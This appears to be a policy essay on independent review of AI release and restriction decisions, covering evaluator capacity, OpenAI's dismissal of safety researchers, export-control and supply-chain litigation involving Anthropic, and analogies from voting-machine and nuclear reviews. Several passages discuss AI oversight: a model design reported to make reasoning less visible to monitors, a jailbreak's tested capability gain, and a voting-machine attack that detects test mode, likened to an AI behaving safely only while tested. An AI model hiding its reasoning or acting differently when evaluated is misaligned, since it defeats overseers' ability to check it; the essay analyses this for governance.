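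In September, six companies signed the White House accord, which includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. If each wanted six METR researchers, as Anthropic has, METR would need 36 researchers, which is most of its total staff, counting those who run its offices. Other evaluators can share the work, though most are small too. The sector can probably manage several deep investigations a year, but it could not continuously assess every large developer.

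More money will help only gradually. According to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR hired researchers from leading PhD programmes in the first half of 2026 and gave some contractors permanent jobs. But developers often want to hire the same people who can tell whether a model is hiding an ability, and developers can offer them shares.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company also needs employees who are willing to talk to it. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

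The dismissals followed an inquiry into a leak. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that an article in September had described the design of OpenAI's model Astra, which was said to improve performance while making the model's reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of passing design details to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face incident. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* adds that security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their messages with Greenblatt to disappear. OpenAI fired all three a week later.

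Korbak and Balesni link their dismissal to their contact with evaluators. The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak, who was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation. He said the company told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

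Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking trade secrets and denied having shared any. The three researchers wrote in their open letter that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* includes a company statement saying that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in their letter. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company later referred to a "pattern of misconduct"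 but gave no public details. The researchers deny responsibility for the leak.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Disappearing messages remove evidence an investigator would want, but people also use them as an ordinary security measure. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, but outsiders can't test its accusation without knowing what it thinks the three disclosed. Both accounts may be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful work with evaluators, and a company can enforce its rules more strictly against its critics.

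Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to reduce its work with METR. OpenAI continued working with METR, but the work they agreed on in November was narrower than METR had proposed.

Balesni said former colleagues told him they were afraid to speak. This is second-hand evidence from someone in a dispute with the company. But employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't easily tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, and the safest choice is to say very little. An evaluator could then have permission to interview staff and still learn nothing important.

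Written rules about what employees may share with evaluators would help. Anthropic tells its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as the design of its models. That rule would also have forbidden the disclosure OpenAI suspected, but it makes the limit clear to employees. A developer could go further and let an outside reviewer see its reasons whenever it disciplines someone over contact with an evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie propose a protected channel for evaluators to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

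### Who should pay?

Anthropic pays Accenture directly, citing the urgency of the work, but says that in the long term funding should come from "pooled or government sources". People have proposed or tried several ways to separate evaluators from the companies they examine.

Philanthropy already supports much of the sector and lets METR refuse developers' money, but it can make an evaluator dependent on a donor instead of a developer. Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures AI progress, lists in *Funders* a gift of $22.7 million from a single foundation, Coefficient Giving, in October 2026. Donors can lose interest. Many of those who pay for research into AI disasters also already believe that the danger is serious, so a developer can dismiss an alarming report as what the donors wanted to hear. Having many donors, as METR does, reduces the risk from a donor losing interest more than it reduces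 this suspicion of bias.

Under a levy, developers would still pay for evaluations, but they would not choose the evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading company put 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund, which would select and pay evaluators. A company that spent $100 billion would owe $50 million. They want an independent non-profit to run the fund and the Frontier Model Forum to provide the first money.

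Because contributions under this plan would be voluntary, a company that disliked the fund's choice of evaluator could threaten to stop contributing, and the fund might choose more lenient evaluators to keep the company's money. A law could make contributions compulsory, but evaluators would still have a financial interest in the industry's growth because their income would rise with its spending. Charging each frontier developer a fixed amount would avoid that.

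A government evaluator needs no money from developers and can use classified intelligence about attackers. But it isn't independent of the government, which is a serious flaw when the disputed decision is the government's own. CAISI belongs to the department that restricted Fable 5, and officials had reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations. An agency with its own budget and a legal right to publish would be better protected, although politicians would still control its funding. An evaluator in another country could also repeat a disputed test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is developing shared ways to measure advanced AI, and its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

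A regulator could instead assign private evaluators, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. The greatest danger is assigning an evaluator who doesn't know the system. That evaluator may miss a flaw that one chosen by the developer would have found, and the official appointment would make the mistaken reassurance more convincing. The regulator could reduce this risk by keeping a list of evaluators qualified for each kind of test and drawing from it at random. The developer could object to a particular evaluator only by showing a conflict of interest.

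A compulsory levy combined with assigned evaluators comes closest to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat. The body that assigns evaluators should have no part in deciding whether to release or restrict a model, because it could otherwise choose evaluators likely to support its decisions. Until a legislature creates such a system, a developer could pay three years of funding in advance into an outside fund, with no right to a refund, and let the fund choose the evaluator. The developer would then have little financial influence over the evaluator, though it could still deny the evaluator access.

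## Who can overturn a decision, and what if the evidence is secret?

An evaluator can publish a finding that a decision was wrong, but someone else has to change it. Nobody outside the administration ruled on the Fable 5 order while it was in force. Two courts did rule on the Pentagon's earlier decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, one in favor of the company and the other in favor of the government.

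### What review requires

US agencies normally work under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. *The National Security Administrative State* (Donohue, 2026) explains that courts must set aside an agency's decision if it is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's powers, breaks required procedure or violates the Constitution. The Act makes exceptions for military and foreign affairs, but Donohue counts hundreds of national security cases that have involved the Act. After one of these cases, the government changed how people can challenge their place on the No Fly List.

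Whatever law applies, useful review depends on six things:

| What review requires | What goes wrong without it | The Fable 5 order |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Officials can think of better ones later | A letter that named a risk but gave no evidence for it |
| A preserved record | Nobody can tell what officials knew when they decided | None made public |
| Notice | The company can't prepare an answer | Hours at most |
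| A chance to answer | Simple mistakes survive | Phone calls on the day of the order |
| A deadline for the review | The company may win too late for it to matter | None |
| A body able to change the result | A justified complaint achieves nothing | The Commerce Department alone changed the order |

The record has to include evidence against the decision. If officials can add to the record after someone sues, a judge will be reviewing the decision using material that officials didn't rely on when they made it.

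### Lawful procedure and correct findings

A review body can check whether officials followed the law, or whether they were right about the model. Courts are much better at the first. A judge reviewing the Fable 5 order could have asked whether the Commerce Department had the power to issue it and had given Anthropic its reasons, but could not have run the jailbreak on four other models to measure its capability gain.

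The APA's ban on arbitrary decisions gives judges a limited power to review the technical question. They can reject an explanation that contradicts the evidence or ignores an important part of the problem. If officials had never considered whether other models could find the same flaws, a judge might have rejected their decision for that reason. But if two competent laboratories disagreed about the answer, a judge would normally let officials choose between them.

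This limits the value of a successful challenge. A court that finds a faulty procedure often sends the decision back to officials, who can then reach the same result with better reasons. Officials can also follow every required step and still be wrong about what a jailbreak does.

### The legal basis for the Fable 5 letter

The letter Anthropic received on 12 June was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, uses these letters to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, without public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, often before issuing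 a broader public rule.

Early commentators had to guess which law the department was using. After Bloomberg published the letter, Harvard Law Review analysed it and identified two provisions. Section 744.22 of the export regulations concerns military-intelligence users in a set of countries that includes China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

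Section 744.22 is an odd basis for an order that covered foreign nationals from every country. The government's best answer is probably that the section also covers the risk of diversion. Lutnick's mention of "diversion risks" when he lifted the controls fits this reading. A user in France could pass the model's answers to a military-intelligence agency in China, so officials could treat any foreign user as a possible route, but an American user could pass on the same answers.

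There is also a more basic doubt about whether using a hosted model is an export at all. The regulations cover sending an item abroad and releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's computers. Harvard Law Review points out that BIS has classified cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone does not count as a release.

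The department could reply that a user can extract some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review counters by comparing the situation to ordinary software. Giving a foreigner object code (the version that a computer runs) in the United States does not count as an export under the rule on releases, even though an engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code (the version that people write).

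Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggested another legal basis the day before the letter became public. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might itself be an export. That could justify a control on dangerous answers. But the published letter restricted the two models as a whole and named no controlled item that their answers would help make.

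Rozenshtein also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. This is evidence that lawmakers thought existing law did not clearly cover remote access, though legislatures sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

The legal argument for the order was strongest for the smallest group it covered, Anthropic engineers who are foreign nationals and work directly with the weights. These engineers receive the technology, and Harvard Law Review accepts that this is probably a release. The argument is much weaker for the hundreds of millions of people who could only type into the product.

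Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, made a broader argument in its lawsuit of 23 June. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Legion relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political importance. That doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February decision striking down the administration's emergency tariffs. No court ruled on Legion's argument while the controls were in force.

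### How far courts can check an export control

Section 4821 of title 50 exempts decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), including its rules on public comment and judicial review. A former official quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* called this a "carveout". A company therefore can't ask a judge to set aside an export control simply because officials had poor evidence or reasoned badly.

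Despite the exemption, a company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or went plainly beyond their powers, but the second argument rarely succeeds. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected that argument from Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that the department had put on its Entity List of restricted foreign parties. The company did not show that the department had broken a clear and specific limit in the law, as the argument requires.

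Anthropic or Legion would have faced the same test. A judge might think that "export" poorly describes answering a prompt, but still not find that Congress had plainly forbidden the department to read it that way. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret unclear laws themselves instead of deferring to agencies, which might help a challenger. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, still expects courts to uphold the department's broad view of national security in Entity List cases.

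Moloney criticises the Entity List for its thinly explained decisions, long delays and limited court review. She wants the department to give each listed company factual reasons and cite the exact provision it allegedly triggered. An interagency committee does, however, decide which companies are listed. Kessler told Congress that the Fable 5 order had no interagency review, so Anthropic, an American company, got one fewer internal check than a Chinese company would get before being listed.

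### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The supply-chain dispute began over a contract. The Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic accepted most of them but refused lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and banned military contractors from doing any business with it.

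The Pentagon made its designations under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims in the California case (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, given it no chance to respond beforehand, gone beyond what the law allowed and acted arbitrarily.

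The government's whole case for the designation was a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth had ordered the designation. Emil Michael, who had been negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote it. The department's rules required a risk assessment from a different official, its under secretary for intelligence. The law also required Hegseth to determine that no milder measure would be enough and to tell Congress which ones he had considered. Lin found only standard phrases about this in the record.

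Michael's main worry was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave the court evidence that it can't access a model once the model is on the Pentagon's systems, and that the department tests every new version before using it. The government did not dispute this, but argued that Anthropic might one day supply a sabotaged update. Lin wrote that Anthropic could have "readily dispelled" the original misunderstanding if anyone had shown it the claim first.

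This is very strong evidence for giving a company notice. The mistake concerned a simple technical fact that Anthropic's engineers could have explained in an afternoon, and nothing in the memo needed to stay secret. The government later filed the entire record on the court's public docket.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin said the Pentagon was free to do. But it doesn't explain why a company that made soap for the army should have had to stop using Claude in its accounts department, as Hegseth's ban required.

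### The opposite result in Washington

The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The D.C. Circuit upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for its view. Anthropic had trained restrictions into Claude, which had sometimes refused government users' requests. Officials could reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude might fail when needed.

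The two laws use different words. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the 2018 Act covers the risk that a supplier may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and that the majority did not think the supplier had to intend harm. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed because she thought Congress was worried about sabotage by foreign adversaries, not about an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its product.

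The judges also disagreed about urgency. Lin found no emergency that justified acting before Anthropic could respond. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that there was one, partly because war with Iran began within days of the dispute. It also held that the department had given Anthropic prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterwards.

Neither court tested Claude. They reached different results mainly because they interpreted different laws and trusted the government to different degrees. The same factors could decide a future AI dispute, even if both sides agreed on every test result.

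On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in mid-November. Such requests usually fail, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has better odds because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. Lin's permanent injunction does not affect the surviving designation, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat it as fully in force.

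The cases took 171 days in California and 200 in Washington, although the D.C. Circuit had agreed to expedite its case. Restrictions on an AI model may end or do most of their damage long before that, so it matters a great deal whether a court suspends them in the first weeks. Lin suspended the government's measures while she considered the case. The D.C. Circuit refused to do so in April, weighing what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the needs of a military at war.

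### Ralls and the right to see unclassified evidence

The Pentagon's record turned out to contain no secrets, but officials will sometimes have real secrets to protect. US courts have settled part of this problem. In 2012 Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, near airspace the US Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects. Ralls had been able to argue its case to the committee, but nobody had shown it the evidence against it.

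In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) the D.C. Circuit ruled that the government had violated Ralls's right to due process. Officials had to tell the company what they planned to do, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. They could keep the classified evidence secret. Congress had barred courts from reviewing the president's judgement about the danger, so the judges ruled only on the procedure. Ralls and the government settled in 2015, and no court decided whether the company's wind farms were a threat.

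The D.C. Circuit applied a similar rule in August 2026 to Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. According to a summary by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the ruling requires the government to disclose its unclassified material before the decision and accept at least a written reply, unless it can show a particular need for urgency. Just over five weeks later, the D.C. Circuit accepted the Pentagon's claim of urgency against Anthropic.

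This right would have been useful in the Fable 5 dispute. The Export Control Reform Act's exemption from the APA does not remove constitutional rights, and Amazon's report was a private company's research. Urgency might have justified acting before hearing from Anthropic, but it would have been a poor reason to still be withholding the evidence a week later.

However, while *Ralls* helps a company whose property or business is at stake, it probably doesn't help the customers who lose a tool or the people a released model might harm. It also gives officials a reason to classify more. If a government laboratory ran its own test of a jailbreak under the classified benchmarking now planned, it could classify the results to avoid showing them to the developer.

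Officials could reduce the second problem by separating technical evidence from intelligence. The government seldom has good reason to hide from a model's developer whether a jailbreak works or how many other models can do the same, but it may well need to keep secret how it learned that a foreign agency was using the model. A judge could insist that the government disclose the technical evidence even when it withholds the intelligence.

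### Special advocates

The company still won't be able to see some of the evidence. Congress has sometimes let judges read such evidence without showing it to the other side. For example, under the law on foreign terrorist organisations, as Donohue describes it, a court can set aside a designation that lacks substantial support in the record or in classified information submitted to the court. The judge then hears only the government's explanation of what the secret evidence means.

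In Britain, when the government relies on secret evidence, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate can represent the other side's interests in the closed part of the hearing. The advocate reads the evidence and can argue that the government should disclose more, cross-examine its witnesses and point out weaknesses in its case. Parliament created the role in 1997 for immigration cases involving national security, after the European Court of Human Rights had criticised the previous system. The Justice and Security Act 2013 made closed hearings available in civil cases generally.

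The main weakness is that once special advocates have read the secret evidence, they need the court's permission to talk to the people they represent, and the government can object. The advocates also struggle to find expert witnesses with clearance, and the government often discloses material late. In 2011, when ministers proposed extending closed hearings, most serving special advocates told them the procedure was inherently unfair.

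Michael's memo shows how badly this could work for AI. If the Pentagon had classified it, a special advocate would have read that Anthropic could switch off Claude during a battle, but could not have asked Anthropic whether that was true. The advocate, as a barrister, might not even have realised that the claim was doubtful. An engineer at the company is usually best placed to correct a technical error, and closed hearings exclude that engineer.

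British judges use a partial remedy called gisting. In 2009 the House of Lords ruled that people under control orders, which severely restricted terrorism suspects' movements, must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocates useful instructions. A government can do this without revealing its sources. In Anthropic's case, the government could have said, "We believe you can disable the model after we install it," and received a correction the same day.

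But in 2011 the UK Supreme Court held that an immigration officer who claimed discrimination after losing his security clearance had no absolute right to a gist. An AI company's claim for lost business would probably get weaker protection than a person's claim to liberty. A law on AI decisions should therefore require a gist of every technical allegation and give the special advocate a security-cleared technical adviser from the start.

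### The H5N1 papers

Scientists have dealt with dangerous evidence differently, by asking a panel of specialists to read it and advise. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

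The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity read both papers before publication. In December 2011 the government announced that the board had unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work. The board could not order this, but the journals waited while officials looked for a way to share those details with scientists who needed them.

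The board met again in March 2012 to consider revised papers. This time it voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's and by 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. Several things had changed:

- The authors had explained their results more clearly. Fouchier's new version made plain that his virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air, contrary to what many people had believed.
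- The board had heard new evidence, some of it not public, that knowing the mutations could help health workers watch for dangerous strains in nature.
- Nobody had found a practical way to give the details only to those who needed them.
- The US government had just issued a policy for overseeing research of this kind.

Both papers came out in full within three months. The episode suggests that a panel can examine dangerous details in confidence, give public reasons and change its mind. Letting the people under review answer was also valuable, because part of the board's alarm came from a misunderstanding that Fouchier could correct.

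Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained that the agenda and choice of speakers for the second vote had favoured publication. Six members still thought Fouchier's paper was too dangerous to publish in full, and the board could not prove them wrong by waiting to see what happened. A panel on AI would face the same difficulty, so it should choose its own witnesses and tests, and publish its votes and dissents.

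### When a company makes the decision

Almost none of this law applies when a developer makes the decision, because the APA and the constitutional right to due process bind governments. If Anthropic withdraws a model, its customers can sue under their contracts, but those contracts usually let a developer change or end the service. If OpenAI releases a dangerous model, victims can sue for damages, provided they can trace the harm to the model. A board of directors can overrule a chief executive, but it answers to the company and its owners. No outsider has a general right to demand the reasons for a decision to withdraw or release a model, or to reverse it.

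Withdrawing a model should be treated differently from releasing one. A company should not have to keep selling a model it believes is dangerous, even if it tested the model poorly. It could still owe notice and a brief written reason to customers who depend on the model for something like hospital work. A release can hurt people who never agreed to any contract, so the case for letting an outside body stop a release is much stronger. If the developer plans to publish the weights, that review has to happen before publication.

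A developer could create such a body voluntarily. In 2020, Meta set up an Oversight Board for its social media platforms and promised to obey the board's rulings on whether individual posts should stay up. The board's policy recommendations are only advice. An AI developer could promise that if its outside evaluators objected to a release, it would wait up to ten days for a panel to rule, and then obey the ruling.

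A company can usually rewrite its own promises, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause development. A developer could make its promise harder to escape by putting it in a contract that an outside body can enforce. Only legislation would bind developers that refused to sign such a contract.

### A technical panel beside the court

Judges can appoint their own experts under the Federal Rules of Evidence. But in an emergency, a judge might spend the first week looking for someone with the right knowledge, a security clearance and no ties to the developer or its rivals. A standing panel would avoid that search. Britain already puts specialists on the bench in some secret cases. The tribunal that hears national security immigration appeals, for example, normally includes a member with security experience.

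Rasser proposes a more powerful body, a new federal agency with protected funding and leaders on fixed terms. The agency would have 72 hours to check an urgent claim about a model and could then impose a temporary restriction. It would have to give the developer a full written decision within 30 days. The government would have to prove its case, restrictions would lapse if officials missed a deadline, and courts would review the result.

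Seventy-two hours is very short, but Rasser argues that the agency would be checking one claim against measurements it already had from testing the model before release. It is plausible that this would be enough time for a jailbreak that anyone can try 59 times in an afternoon, but not for a claim that takes human volunteers or months of logs to test. He would build the agency around CAISI, which he says has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024. He accepts that CAISI is not independent today, because the commerce secretary can remove its leaders at will.

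Giving technical experts this much influence raises two serious objections. Experts on frontier models often have ties to developers, and a panel of them might share the same blind spots. Judges might also accept whatever the panel concluded, which would leave specialists to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Both objections are reasons to prefer a panel that only answers narrow factual questions over an agency that also decides what to do. In the Fable 5 case, a panel could have reported whether Amazon's technique worked on a frozen copy of the model, how often it worked, and how much it added to what other models could already do. A court could have decided whether export law covered a hosted model and whether Anthropic had a fair chance to reply. The commerce secretary would still have decided how much risk the country should accept. If the panel had found no capability gain and the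 secretary had kept the model suspended anyway, he would have had to explain why in writing, and a judge could have checked his explanation against the panel's report.

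## Where has independent review worked or failed in other fields?

Nobody has yet tried that division of work between a technical panel, a court and a responsible official on an AI model. Other fields have tried parts of it, with very different results. In 2007 California restricted its voting machines a week after researchers published evidence that they could take control of the machines. In Britain, hundreds of criminal convictions relied on accounting software, the first in about 2000, but no court ruled until 2019 that the software had been unreliable.

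### California's voting machines

Debra Bowen became California's secretary of state in January 2007, having promised in her campaign to re-examine the state's electronic voting machines. Counties may use only systems that the secretary has approved. The secretary can withdraw approval from a defective or unacceptable system, normally with six months' notice, under what is now Section 19232 of the California Elections Code. California had moved its presidential primary to 5 February 2008, so Bowen had to decide by early August 2007 whether to withdraw approval from any systems.

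She published draft criteria for comment in March and hired the University of California to do the tests. The university assembled 42 researchers, according to one of them, Matt Blaze, in *California voting systems code review now released*. For each of three systems, made by Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia, one team read the source code, another attacked the machines, and another examined the manuals and earlier test reports. Two specialists also checked whether voters with disabilities could use the machines.

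*Questions persist about California vote system review* (Zambon, 2007) reports that the manufacturers were to pay most of the expected $1.8 million cost. But Bowen's office chose the university, and the university's professors chose the experts, so the manufacturers did not pick their examiners. Up to 40 visitors at a time could watch the attackers through cameras, with the sound off to protect trade secrets. County officials complained that some reviewers had already spoken out against electronic voting. That is a fair reason to check the reviewers' work closely, although nearly everyone who understood these machines had an opinion about them.

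In *Security Evaluation of the Sequoia Voting System*, Vigna, Kemmerer and colleagues describe an attack that one team developed between 12 June and 10 July. The team made a USB drive that infected the computer a county uses to prepare an election. That computer then infected the cartridges that load ballots onto touch-screen machines, and the cartridges replaced each machine's software with the team's own. Before an election, officials switch these machines into a special mode to test their accuracy. The team's software could detect that mode, count correctly during the test and change votes afterwards. An AI model that recognised a safety test could similarly behave safely during the test and unsafely afterwards, without an attacker's help.

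These attacks didn't require the source code. A separate team read the code and found significant weaknesses throughout the system, according to Sherr, Stegers and Yee (2007), who were members of that team. The two teams therefore reached similar conclusions using different methods. A confidential report described the attacks in detail, so the state could have asked another laboratory to repeat them. The public could read only what the flaws were and what they allowed an attacker to do.

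A consultant who reviewed Sequoia's system for Alameda County in October 2006 had reached the opposite conclusion, calling the system "inherently secure". The consultant had noticed some of the same flaws, such as encryption keys that anyone with physical access to a machine could discover, but had assumed that the county's precautions would deal with them. *Overview of Red Team Reports* (Bishop, 2007) explains that the university's attackers were told not to assume this.

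### Did the tests ignore election day?

Sequoia Voting Systems (2007) called the review an unrealistic worst case. The attackers had several weeks alone with the machines in a laboratory, while a real county keeps its machines in a guarded warehouse and puts numbered seals on them. California also used parallel testing, in which officials take a few machines out of service on election day and cast practice votes on them as voters would. Software written to miscount votes whenever it was out of test mode would miscount these too, and the officials would notice. Sequoia wanted the researchers to attack a mock county with a team defending it.

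The objection is partly right. The tests measured the strength of the machines' own defenses, not the chance that someone could steal an election. The researchers also did not investigate whether anyone had ever altered a real count. Tests of an AI model with its safeguards off have the same limit.

But some of the precautions failed when researchers tried them. Vigna and colleagues easily got past seals that Sequoia's own representatives had put on. Parallel testing can also miss software that starts cheating only after a particular, unlikely combination of votes. The researchers described such an attack on a ballot-counting machine but did not test it. Blaze rejected the criticism that the review was unrealistic, arguing that the source-code reports showed that the machines' built-in defences did not work (quoted by Schneier, in *More on the California Voting Machine Review*).

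A longer review could have tested the precautions as well as the machines, and Matt Bishop, who led the attack teams, named lack of time as the study's major problem. People who wanted to respond to the findings also had little time. Bowen published the attack teams' reports on Friday 27 July and held the public hearing on Monday 30 July. According to minutes from CACEO (2007), the association of California's election officials, one county official told Bowen before the hearing that a weekend was not enough. Bowen said she was not happy with the schedule either, and blamed manufacturers who had sent their code late. The source-code reports came out only after the hearing, so nobody could comment on them there.

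### What California decided

On 3 August, Bowen withdrew approval from all three systems and immediately reapproved them with conditions. Government Technology reports that the conditions limited Diebold and Sequoia touch-screens to early voting and one machine in each polling place for voters with disabilities. Hart's machines also had to meet new conditions, but SC Media's *California decertifies four e-voting companies* reports that Bowen did not limit their number. This was more precise than a ban because it kept the machines for the voters who most needed them and reduced the number of votes an attacker could reach.

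A fourth manufacturer, ES&S, did not hand over its InkaVote system until 26 June, two months after the deadline and too late for the tests. Bowen withdrew its approval, saying the company had prevented her from reviewing it. According to the California Secretary of State's *Conditional Approval of Election Systems and Software Inka Vote Plus*, a second group of experts tested InkaVote that autumn. They removed its seals with household chemicals and tools, and could put them back without detection. In January 2008 Bowen let Los Angeles use InkaVote to print ballots and warn voters of mistakes, but not to count votes.

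That rule gave manufacturers a strong reason to cooperate, since a company could not keep its approval by delaying. But it could have been applied more evenly. The Los Angeles county clerk pointed out that Diebold and Hart had also missed the deadline without penalty, though both delivered in time for testing.

The manufacturers and counties could challenge Bowen's decisions in court. San Diego and other counties sued over her order to hand-count more ballots after close contests, and in 2008 a state appeals court ruled that she should have followed California's procedure for making regulations. She then reissued the requirement as an emergency regulation. The court could rule on her procedure without deciding how easily an attacker could take over a voting machine.

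The California Secretary of State still publishes the contract, reports and hearing transcript from the *Top-to-Bottom Review*, the objections of manufacturers and counties, and each decision with its later revisions. Someone who thinks Bowen, the Secretary of State at the time, was too harsh can find the evidence to argue it there.

### Europe's nuclear stress tests

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power and cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Two weeks later, European Union leaders asked for "stress tests" of every nuclear plant in the bloc. According to the Stress Test Peer Review Board's *Peer review report* (2012), the exercise covered over 140 reactors and was the first of its kind to involve so many countries. National regulators would use the results to decide what each plant had to improve to keep operating.

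European regulators and the European Commission published a common specification for new tests of nuclear plants in May 2011. Plants already had to withstand the worst earthquake and flood their designers had planned for. Operators now had to assess what would happen in worse conditions. They had to assume that the plant lost power and cooling, however unlikely this was, and then that its backup systems failed one after another. They also had to look for "cliff edges", where slightly worse conditions would cause a sudden disaster. For example, a plant with defences against a five-metre flood and emergency generators 20 centimetres above that level might meet its design standard, but a flood of five and a half metres could leave it with no power.

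Each operator assessed its own nuclear plant, and the national regulator checked the assessment and wrote a report. A team from other countries then reviewed the report. The European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG) and the European Commission count 17 national reports and 80 reviewers from 24 nations. Countries with no nuclear plants, such as Austria and Ireland, also took part. Slides from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2012) list Japan and the United States among the observers. ENSREG published all the national and peer review reports on its website, held two public meetings and let outsiders submit questions for the reviewers.

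The reviewers worked from January to April 2012. Part of their job was to check that each country had followed the specification and overlooked nothing important, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The European Commission explains that they visited selected sites but left inspection to the national authorities. The review let them compare countries and question weak reasoning. They relied largely on the operators' data and calculations rather than reproducing the analysis, so an error in those could have gone undetected through all three stages.

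The common questions still revealed serious weaknesses. The Commission reported in October 2012 that nearly every plant needed improvements. At four reactors in two countries, operators would have had less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all power or the means of removing heat. A single operator might have treated that figure as normal, but comparison with other reactors showed that it was unusually short.

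The reviewers recommended improvements in four areas, including protection of the containment, the structure that keeps radioactive material from escaping (Dalton, 2012, *Final Stress Test Report Highlights Four Main Areas For Improvement*). They could not order a plant to make a repair or shut down, because each country's regulator kept that power.

### What the nuclear tests left out

Greenpeace's *Nuclear Stress Tests* (2012) says the tests ignored ageing equipment and design faults, and paid little attention to several reactors failing at once, as happened at Fukushima. Greenpeace opposes nuclear power, but anyone could check this criticism against the published specification. The tests also excluded deliberate attacks. A separate group considered plant security, which ENSREG's *Nuclear safety stress tests* describes as outside the regulators' remit.

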